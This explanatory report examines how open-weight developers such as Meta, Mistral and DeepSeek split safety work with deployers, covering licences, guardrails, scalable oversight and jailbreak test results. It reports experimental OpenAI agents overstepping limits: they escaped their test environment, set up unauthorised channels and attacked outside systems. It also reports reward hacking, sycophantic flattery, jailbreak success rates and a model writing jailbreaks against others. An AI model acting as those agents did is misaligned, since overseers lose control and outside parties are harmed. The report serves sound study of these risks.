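# Open-weight AI developers and the view that alignment is a downstream responsibility

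## What changes when a model's weights are released?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China have published such models. Anthropic lets outsiders use its models only through its own apps and programming interfaces, and OpenAI does the same with its most capable systems. Companies that publish weights have often argued that the people who build on a model should do much of the work of making it safe. Whether they are right depends on what a developer can still do after releasing the weights, and on which of two different problems people mean by "alignment".

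### What the weights contain

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are numbers, set during training, that give the strength of each connection between units. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end chip. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time, but copying it only requires downloading the file.

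The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages in which developers set a model's weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in any particular way. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and penalises those they dislike.

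Developers can add safeguards during both pre-training and post-training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pre-training data, especially hazardous biological knowledge. In post-training, it taught the models to refuse requests for things like illicit advice and to resist "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round a refusal. These safeguards are model-level, meaning that they are part of the weights and are included when someone downloads the file. But the refusal behaviour is stored in the same billions of numbers as what the model has learned about grammar and chemistry, and fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can change it like any other behaviour.

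People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what most developers publish. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that puts few limits on use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence terms and only the code needed to run them. Access to closed models varies too. Some companies offer only an app, some offer a programming interface, and some let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own machines. For safety, the important distinction is between fine-tuning on the company's machines and downloading the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the same distinction, because a developer that hosts the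 model can still update filters, monitor usage or shut the system down.

### One request, two routes

Most people only use a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and content checks. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products with different system-level safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. These safeguards are placed around the weights, so a copy of the weights alone would not include them.

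Suppose someone asks a closed model how to grow a virus in the laboratory, a question that a vaccine researcher and an attacker might word identically. The company first considers what it knows about the account. In cybersecurity, for instance, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Next, a classifier, a smaller AI system trained to spot one kind of content, reads the question. If the classifier flags the question in Anthropic's Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. If the question gets through, the main model may still refuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) notes that classifiers can also check the answer before or after the user receives it. Later, the company looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards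 for Claude* (2025) lists warnings and account termination among the possible responses.

The company can revise any of this while the product is running. Fable 5 launched with a biology filter so broad that it caught ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, and customers didn't have to install anything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85% in testing.

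A user can also put the same question to a copy of gpt-oss-120b running on their own machine. OpenAI does not know that this user exists and receives no record of the exchange. No filter screens the question unless the user has installed one, and the user can switch it off. The model's refusal training remains in the weights, so an unmodified copy may well decline to answer.

| Step | Closed model on the developer's servers | Downloaded model on someone else's machine |
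|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer | Deployer, if it has any |
| Filters on questions and answers | Developer | Deployer, who may add, replace or remove them |
| Trained refusals | Developer, who can retrain at any time | Developer until release, then whoever holds the copy |
| Monitoring and bans | Developer | Deployer for its own service; nobody for a private copy |
| Fixes | Developer, for every user at once | Developer may publish a new version; each holder decides whether to use it |
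| Withdrawal | Developer | Nobody, for copies already made |

The left-hand column slightly overstates how well a closed model is protected. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past its safeguards at a high rate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that a company selling access through an interface has only a limited view of what its customers build. The checks in the table also don't have to end when the weights are released. A clinic that offers an open-weight model to its patients can run its own account checks, filters and monitoring. OpenAI expected this and warned that some businesses would need extra safeguards to match the ones in its own products. It also called its document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card", because other people would be building the systems.

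### The parties

"Downstream" covers everything that happens to a model after its developer releases it, which can involve several parties. A host stores the files for download, as the company Hugging Face does, or runs the model on its servers. A fine-tuner trains the model further. A deployer builds a product on it, and a user asks it questions. For example, a legal software firm might take a French developer's model that a volunteer has fine-tuned for drafting contracts, rent a host's servers to run it, and sell the service to solicitors. If its output includes a made-up precedent, the developer, the volunteer, the host, the firm and the solicitor were all involved. One hobbyist with a good computer can also fill every role except the developer's.

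Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that long chains of this sort, often across several jurisdictions, make it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm. Such chains also make it hard to know how people use a model. Hugging Face alone recorded more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month, but a download count doesn't show what people did with the file.

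### Two meanings of "alignment"

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This sensible definition covers two jobs that have rather little in common.

One part of alignment concerns a model's conduct today, such as whether it follows instructions, refuses what a policy forbids and keeps to the task. People can judge this by reading the model's answers, though they will reasonably disagree about what the right conduct is. A poison-control centre wants frank answers about lethal doses, while the maker of a homework app for twelve-year-olds does not. Each can get the conduct it wants with instructions, fine-tuning and filters.

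The other job is to keep a system pursuing its intended aims when it is more capable than the people in charge of it. Human feedback works only while the person giving it can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) argues that people can no longer supply reliable supervision once systems surpass human abilities. A reviewer who cannot follow a long program will reward the version that looks right, and training will then favour programs that look right over ones that work. A scalable alignment agenda is a programme of research into methods meant to keep working after systems surpass human abilities.

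Scalable oversight is a central part of such agendas. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for and against a claim, such as that a program has no security holes, and a human judges the arguments without having to check the program. The hope is that a judge who would never have found a flaw can recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

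How well this works is still unclear. The evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that their staff may struggle to verify the oversight.

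Developers' claim that customers can align a model to their own needs is plausible if it is about how models behave today. If applied to systems more capable than their overseers, it would mean that a clinic or a software firm can solve a problem that the leading laboratories have not solved.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. People have modified open-weight image generators to produce synthetic child sexual abuse material, and Casper and colleagues report that such models are now the most common tools for making it. The harm came from these people's intentions, not from a fault in the models' goals.

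Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that neither its developer nor its user intended. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity research at OpenAI, experimental agents (models that take actions on a computer on their own) got round their restrictions. They set up unauthorised communication channels and broke into systems outside their test environment, including some of Hugging Face's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The agents had been assigned a test of their skill at writing exploits, which did not include attacking another company. OpenAI later built a simulation that offered the same opportunity. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, targeted the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

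Licences that forbid harmful uses and bans on accounts can restrain people, but they don't prevent a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest user. The July incident also happened during the developer's own research, before there was any deployer to take responsibility. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the company's primary lever against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as a further layer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets whatever alignment the developer trained into it, but must build the monitoring themselves.

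Open release does not necessarily make misalignment worse. Tse and colleagues list risks that open release amplifies, but they leave out loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They found no substantial evidence that this risk is greater for open models than for closed ones, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their finding only compares open and closed models, so it is no reason to think the risk is small for either.

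### Responsibility downstream, and no way back

The strongest case for the downstream-responsibility view is that safe behaviour depends on the setting. A deployer who knows the patients, the pupils or the local law can set limits that a distant developer would get wrong. Open weights let that deployer inspect the model, adapt it and build defences around it, and they let thousands of outsiders look for flaws the developer missed, so safety no longer depends on the judgement of a few companies.

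Much of this is hard to dispute, and Tse and colleagues count outside scrutiny and customisable defences among the real benefits of openness. But they also warn that when a few base models underlie a large share of the world's applications, a flaw in one model appears in every product built on it, and those products can fail together.

Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Four months later it released gpt-oss-120b, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, it cannot roll back in the same way. Hugging Face could take the file down, which would stop many casual users, but anyone who already had a copy could still run and share it.

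A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it can never withdraw them afterward, and supporters of open release accept this. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to spend tens of billions of dollars on open-weight models, but grants that they have no "kill switch". Because release is permanent, Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to set lower warning thresholds than developers of closed models do, and to test before release.

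## What has Meta asked of developers who build on its models?

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, for research only. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that allowed commercial use, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. Alongside it, Meta published a guide for "developers", its term for companies that build products on the model, and revised the guide several times up to Llama 4. Meta kept one sentence unchanged through 2023 and 2024, stating that developers "are responsible for assessing risks" in their chosen use and for applying best practices to make it safe.

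### Four stages of building a product

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) divides product development into four stages. The April 2024 edition, released with Llama 3, keeps the same stages.

A bank that wants a customer-support assistant, for example, would first decide what the assistant is for and who it could harm, perhaps by interviewing likely users. It would also write a content policy stating what the assistant may and may not produce. The policy should reflect local law and the needs of particular users, such as children.

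In the second stage, the bank collects examples that resemble its customers' questions, checks them for biases, and fine-tunes the model on them. Meta suggests that the bank also consider reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a second model trained to predict how annotators would rank different answers. The bank tests the result, partly by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Meta wants red teams to have varied professional backgrounds and wants subject experts to judge the answers.

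In the third stage, the bank puts filters around the model. The simplest is a blocklist of forbidden words, but Meta warns that a word with a sexual meaning in one context may be a medical term in another. A classifier that judges meaning works better but is harder to build. In the fourth stage, the bank tells customers they are talking to a machine and gives them a way to report bad answers. Bank staff review the reports and can use them to train the model further.

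Meta defends leaving so much safety work until after release by arguing that some measures do damage if a developer applies them too early. If the developer filters too much unsafe material out of the training data, for instance, the model may later fail to recognise such material and handle it properly. This argument is stronger for insults, which a chatbot has to recognise, than for virology. Few deployers need a chatbot that knows how to culture a virus, and OpenAI tried to filter hazardous biological knowledge out of gpt-oss before releasing it.

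The four stages also cost money. In 2023 Meta argued that open release helps small organisations because they can't afford to pre-train a model. Such organisations may also struggle to pay for annotators and a red team, and Meta conceded in 2024 that human labelling for regular tests can be expensive. A narrow product needs less of this work than a general chatbot, and a deployer can start from a version that Meta has already tuned. Still, the guide is only advice, and Meta leaves the decision to follow it to each company's legal and risk-management processes.

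### What Meta meant by "alignment"

In 2023 Meta called the second and third stages "fine-tune for product" and "address input- and output-level risks". In April 2024 it renamed them "model-level alignment" and "system-level alignment". Anyone who read only the new headings could conclude that Meta had made its customers responsible for alignment.

Meta had handed deployers a limited responsibility. It used "alignment" to mean compliance with a content policy, and it expected deployers to trade some of that compliance for helpfulness. Its example is a policy against assisting with scams. If a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates, a refusal is arguably the most aligned answer but the least helpful, while a full explanation is the most helpful but the least aligned. A stricter model will also refuse more harmless requests, such as a question about how to protect oneself from identity theft.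 Meta thought this trade-off was probably unavoidable and wanted each deployer to find its own balance.

A bank and a journalism school may well want their assistants to refuse questions about fraud at different rates, and it makes sense to let them choose. But the argument for letting deployers choose only works for conduct that reasonable deployers want to vary, which doesn't include how often an assistant pursues a goal nobody gave it.

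The April guide also contains Meta's best-known line on the subject, which describes Llama as part of a system that "puts the developer in the driver seat". The July edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), for Llama 3.1, repeats it. A smaller change of wording is perhaps more telling, because Meta began to present a duty as a benefit. In 2023 it wrote that companies using open models "will similarly need to ensure" that their products are safe. From April 2024 it wrote that they "will have more power to ensure" this.

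Meta called its approach "system-centric". Meta's *Responsible AI* argues that some protections work only if the model's provider builds them, while others work only if the deployer builds them into a particular application. Meta therefore wants protections at every layer, with the work divided between itself and deployers.

The July 2024 guide applies that division to new abilities. Llama 3.1 could use outside tools such as web search, and it supported eight languages. Meta made deployers responsible for connecting the model to the tools they chose, and advised them to write a policy for this and check that the outside services were sound. Meta had safety-tuned the model only for those eight languages, so a company that fine-tuned it for another language was responsible for making its use in that language safe. Meta's own implementations of Llama 3.1 came with a default safety configuration,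 which deployers could change.

For Llama 4 Meta dropped "Responsible" from the title. Meta's *Developer Use Guide* adds advice on reasoning models and on agents. Meta's *Developer use guide resources* turns the stages into something closer to a checklist:

- **Content policy:** start from an existing list of harms. Meta points to thirteen areas compiled by MLCommons, an industry group, which run from violent crime and weapons to defamation and elections.
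- **Training data:** give annotators plenty of examples, tell them where they must not get material, and consider having two or three people review each item.
- **Evaluation:** use public benchmarks, because private tests make it harder to compare safety across the industry.
- **Filters:** put safeguards around the model. Meta supplies several, including Llama Guard, a guard model that judges whether a prompt or response breaks a written policy.
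- **Transparency:** write a new model card for any customised model, and report harmful output to Meta.

Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends checking all model inputs and outputs, and acknowledges that no single guardrail can prevent every risk. The thirteen areas of harm all concern what a model writes or helps somebody do, and none covers a model that acts against its instructions.

### What Meta did itself

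Meta did some of the work on its models' conduct itself. Before releasing Llama 2, it tried to remove training data from sources that held a lot of personal information. It then fine-tuned a version of the model for safety, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, and red-teamed the model over several rounds. Meta described the same methods for Llama 3, and for Llama 3.1 it also evaluated and red-teamed several uses of outside tools. A developer that downloaded one of the tuned versions was therefore adjusting conduct that Meta had already trained.

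The charge that Meta leaves alignment to developers is fairer for its base models, which it released without safety training alongside the tuned ones. Meta recommended that developers tune these models before using them, to make unsafe answers less likely. A developer who deployed a base Llama model took on most of the work of aligning it, at least in the sense of making it follow a content policy.

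The charge is also partly fair when a deployer goes beyond what Meta tested, such as by adding a ninth language. Meta could hardly have tested every language and tool. But a company that adds one may know less about safety training than Meta does, and the guide makes that company responsible for safety without giving it the expertise it may lack.

The four stages don't cover supervising a model that is more capable than the people in charge of it. That's reasonable in a manual for companies making customer-support assistants. In it, Meta neither asks deployers to solve that problem nor commits to solving it itself, so the manual is poor evidence for either side of an argument about superhuman systems.

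### What the licences require

Meta's guide is optional, but a company must accept the licence to use a Llama model lawfully. Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes any part of the model, agrees to the terms. In return, they may copy, modify and redistribute the model without paying royalties.

Some of the conditions protect Meta's business. The *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) barred people from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. It also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. SK Telecom points out that very few companies reach that threshold.

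Other conditions are about harm. The Llama 2 licence makes Meta's use policy part of the contract. In Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users promise not to use the model to break the law or violate other people's rights, and the first examples listed are violence, terrorism and the exploitation of children. They also promise not to "allow others to use" the model in these ways, so a deployer is responsible to Meta for its customers' conduct as well as its own.

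Meta has little means of enforcing its *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 on private machines, so it relies largely on other people to report violations, and the policy gives an email address for doing so. The policy may well restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation, but it probably won't deter someone making illegal images at home, who has already decided to break the law.

The Llama licences offer the models "as is", without a warranty, and leave the user to bear the risks of using them. Such terms are common in software. If a bank's Llama-based assistant gives a customer ruinous advice, the bank can't point to a promise from Meta in the licence that the model was fit for the job.

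In 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties and leaves the risk with the user, but it has no list of forbidden uses and no limit on the size of companies that can use the model. The model card lists illegal use as out of scope and mentions a usage policy, but the licence doesn't require users to follow that policy. Meta also lists generating training data for other models as an intended use of Glimmer. The Llama 2 licence prohibited this for models outside the Llama 2 family.

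### A closed model, then open weights again

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot away from the company's open-weights strategy. Muse Spark was Meta's first new model in a year and the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division then nine months old. At first, people could use it only through Meta's assistant, Meta AI. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the next version was also available to outside developers through an API.

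| Release | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | Weights for research only |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Weights under a Meta licence, commercial use allowed |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Much the same, with an updated licence |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Weights under a Meta licence |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Weights under a Meta licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No weights |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
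| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Weights under the Muse Model License |

Because Meta kept Muse Spark closed, it could assess the model as part of a system it ran itself. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risks acceptable for deployment within Meta AI. With Llama, Meta had to assess the weights without knowing what systems others would build around them.

Meta made Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters, by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. It works as an agent on a well-equipped home computer with no network connection. In the model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, Meta strongly recommends deploying it "not as an endpoint in itself but as part of an overall AI system" and says deployers should add whatever guardrails their use calls for.

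Meta had given much the same advice before. ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation* summarises the Llama 4 card as saying that the model is not meant to be deployed on its own and that products should include Meta's filters. Meta's developer site still pointed to the older guidance after Glimmer came out. The "Safety" heading in its menu, as on the page for *Muse Spark 1.3*, led to Llama Protections and the Developer Use Guide.

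What Meta trained into the model had changed more. The card lists three mitigations:

- **Safety fine-tuning:** Meta trained Glimmer on selected examples of correct behaviour. Some show an agent staying within the limits of its tools, handling permissions, and ignoring instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads.
- **Safety reinforcement learning:** Training penalised answers that broke Meta's policies and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests.
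- **Appropriate information flows:** Using synthetic data, Meta trained the model to recognise sensitive information, share as little of it as possible, and do work on the user's own device first.

The Llama 2 guide mostly covered what a chatbot might say. Glimmer can take actions, so Meta also tested whether it asks for confirmation before doing something irreversible and whether it stays within the limits set by the software that runs it. OpenAI's experimental agents failed to stay within such limits in July 2026, when they broke out of their test environment. Meta has thus taken on some of the work of preventing misalignment as well as misuse, at least for models as capable as today's. It also assessed Glimmer for chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

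The card's own results show that deployers still have plenty of safety work to do. On one benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on Glimmer succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B, two open-weight models of similar size. On a privacy benchmark's measure of violations, where lower is better, Glimmer scored 26.4, Gemma 12.1 and Qwen 53.4. Glimmer fell between the other two on both benchmarks. An office that lets such an agent read its email and send replies has good reason to follow Meta's advice and have a person confirm any irreversible action.

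Meta also evaluated Glimmer for common uses with filters on its prompts and responses, but someone who downloads only the weights does not get those filters. Meta tells deployers to do their own safety testing and tuning for their application and languages. It says people under 18 shouldn't use the model, but it makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks if their products might reach minors.

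Muse Spark Open is a much larger release, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as a version of the model that Meta had kept closed. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats it as a qualified return to openness. One qualification is that Meta kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

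Meta also sets conditions through its licence. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says that "limited commercial terms" will let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some cannot. Mixpeek, a search-software company, notes that people must obtain access before they can download the model from Hugging Face. Meta had imposed neither restriction on Glimmer, and seems to have reserved its most permissive terms for that less capable model.

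Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training because open weights raise safety considerations of their own. It reports strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured and says the model met the release thresholds in its risk framework. Unlike the Glimmer card, the announcement doesn't describe the extra training. It also doesn't repeat the advice to put guardrails around the model. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and has promised a full evaluation report.

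The extra training has to make up for protections that a downloaded model lacks. Meta credited the closed Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered pre-training data, safety post-training and guardrails around the model. A downloaded copy lacks Meta's guardrails, and it can run on two linked desktop computers that Meta never sees. PyTorch also provides software for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open and for training it with reinforcement learning. Meta used those methods to make Glimmer safer, and a deployer can use them to strengthen or weaken Muse Spark Open's safety training.

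## What do Mistral, DeepSeek and other open-weight developers say?

Meta gave companies that built on Llama 2 a guide, a use policy and a safety-tuned version of the model. Mistral, a French company then a few months old, released its first model in autumn 2023 by posting a download link on Twitter.

### Mistral 7B

The link led to a torrent, a file that people copy from one another's computers instead of a company's server. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* pointed out that nobody can delete such a file while anyone is still sharing it. The model, Mistral 7B, had seven billion parameters and no moderation.

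Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions and Mistral 7B's answers to them. His list and 404 Media's tests showed that the model would explain how to kill one's wife, give instructions for suicide and discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing. It was also inconsistent. It gave a seven-step method in response to a question about attacking a woman in the street, but when a user asked how to beat his wife, it referred him to a therapist.

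Röttger mainly complained that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all. He told 404 Media that the company had either run no safety tests or kept the results to itself, and that if it meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. After he posted the answers, Mistral added a note to its release page to say that the tuned version of the model "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that the company looked forward to working with the community on guardrails.

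Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's founders, defended the release at a conference that October. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), where "developers" means people who build applications, he described Mistral's models as middleware, "almost as a programming language", and said people can use a programming language to write malware too. He thought the best way to ensure safety was to make a model that can answer any prompt and then instruct it on what it may answer. He therefore held "the application maker" responsible for safe distribution, though he accepted that companies like Mistral should supply tools for adding guardrails.

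The comparison with a programming language is only partly fair. Few people blame Python's designers when someone writes malware in it, but Python doesn't contain instructions for making a bomb, and Mistral 7B would give detailed ones. Someone who downloads the model and asks for them at home isn't using anybody's application, so no application maker can take responsibility.

Mensch's argument doesn't rebut Röttger's complaint either. Even if Mensch was right that application makers should add the safeguards, they would need to know that the model had none, and Mistral didn't tell firms that when they built chatbots on Mistral 7B in its first days.

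Mistral also argued that open models would themselves protect against misuse because public institutions and companies could audit them for flaws. Röttger's list was such an audit, and Mistral published its warning only afterwards. The episode is decent evidence that outsiders will find problems in an open model. It also shows the limits of finding them after release, because the torrent was already in circulation.

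### Mistral in 2026

A more recent statement of Mensch's view is harder to verify. In April 2026 Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters. According to ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, the model's card includes a sentence saying that deployers "bear primary responsibility" for safety controls specific to their use. But ConductAtlas warns that it paraphrased the wording and inferred the division of responsibility partly from what cards for open-weight models usually contain.

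The sentence does not appear in Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, the card that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face. ConductAtlas was tracking a different card, which also covers prices and the features of Mistral's paid interface, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*. The sentence reasonably summarizes what Mensch said in 2023, but it is weak evidence of what Mistral itself wrote in 2026.

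Mistral's Hugging Face card for the model has no safety section. In it, Mistral describes the model's performance, explains how to run and fine-tune it, and promises that it can "follow your instructions to the letter". The card forbids only uses that violate other people's rights, such as their intellectual property, whereas Meta's use policy for Llama forbids far more.

NVIDIA, which hosts a copy of the model, gives deployers more direct advice. Its *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* (2026) tells them to work with their own teams to make sure the model meets their industry's requirements and to address unforeseen misuse. It also lists the training, testing and evaluation data as undisclosed, so deployers have to do this work without knowing what data Mistral used.

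Mistral has made firmer promises about child safety. In *Child abuse prevention*, it commits to removing sexual abuse material from its training data, testing whether its models can produce such material, and putting a child safety section in its model cards. The Medium 3.5 card on Hugging Face has no such section, so a deployer can't tell from it whether Mistral ran the tests.

Mistral has done more to provide the tools that Mensch said companies like his should offer. It has a moderation service, and in August 2026 it added a safety model called Shieldstral.

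### DeepSeek tests its own model

DeepSeek has published much more than Mistral about how its model behaves without protection. In January 2025, it released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A later version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, includes a long safety report.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes R1's safety training. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. This model scored R1's written reasoning as well as its final answer. DeepSeek used rewards of this type only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that longer use may lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing what the scores are meant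 to measure.

DeepSeek also runs what it calls a risk control system around R1 in its own service. The system compares each user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to check R1's answer against eleven safety standards. The service can then retract the answer. The protection depends heavily on the keyword list, because V3 checks only conversations with a match.

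DeepSeek published the instructions to V3 in full, so deployers can copy them. Some of the standards would suit almost any company, such as the ban on advice about making weapons. Others reflect a particular setting, such as the bans on glorifying "counter-mainstream culture" and on teaching people to get round network restrictions. A newspaper or a human-rights group might well want the opposite, and DeepSeek tells deployers that they can write their own standards. These differing needs are one of the better practical arguments for leaving filters to deployers.

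Guo and colleagues then compared R1 with other models on six public benchmarks:

- **Simple Safety Tests** covers requests about illegal items, physical harm, scams, child abuse and self-harm.
- **BBQ** measures bias about traits such as age, race and religion.
- **Anthropic Red Team** uses attacks that people wrote while trying to provoke bad answers.
- **XSTest** checks for harmful answers and also for needless refusals.
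- **Do-Not-Answer** contains questions that a model should decline, in 61 risk types.
- **HarmBench** includes standard harmful requests and requests for copyrighted text.

R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 with risk control and 85.9 without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 94.6 and GPT-4o 92.2. The paper reports a separate R1 score without risk control only for HarmBench, where it fell from 89.3 to 35.0, so that benchmark accounts for the entire drop in the average. DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 did not refuse. Printing song lyrics is much less worrying than helping to build weapons, so the low score alone is little evidence about serious harm.

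For its own, more informative test, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They then combined questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a plain refusal, and its labels matched human ones in more than 95% of the cases DeepSeek sampled.

| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
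|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than any competitor when risk control was on, but about six in seven of its answers were unsafe when it was off. DeepSeek describes the model's safety without risk control as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is roughly true for direct questions but not for jailbreaks.

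DeepSeek argues that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because a copy running on someone else's machine has no risk control. This explains part of the gap with closed models, whose scores include any filters their developers run. It can't explain why R1 did so much worse than V3, which gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of jailbreaks. DeepSeek built both models on the same base model and tested both without filters, so the difference must come from how DeepSeek later trained them, before any deployer was involved.

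Outside researchers had already reported the problem in April 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and presents some evidence that it was much less safe than V3. The researchers also used R1 to write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on safety-trained versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. A weakness in one company's open model can therefore cause problems for deployers who use another company's model.

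### What DeepSeek asks of deployers

DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service add a similar risk control system. The advice is sensible, and the results show that it would help, but risk control also raised R1's refusal rate on direct questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek prefers models to answer with a suitable warning rather than simply decline. A deployer that copied the system exactly would also have to run V3, which has 671 billion parameters, alongside R1.

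The advice does nothing to stop someone who wants harmful answers and runs the model privately. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections, but they don't offer a remedy.

DeepSeek took its competitors' scores on several benchmarks from a public leaderboard in April 2025, about three months after it released R1's weights, so a company that adopted R1 in its first weeks could not have consulted these results. It recommended risk control in the later version of the paper. Mistral also warned about Mistral 7B after releasing it, although DeepSeek's warning contained far more information.

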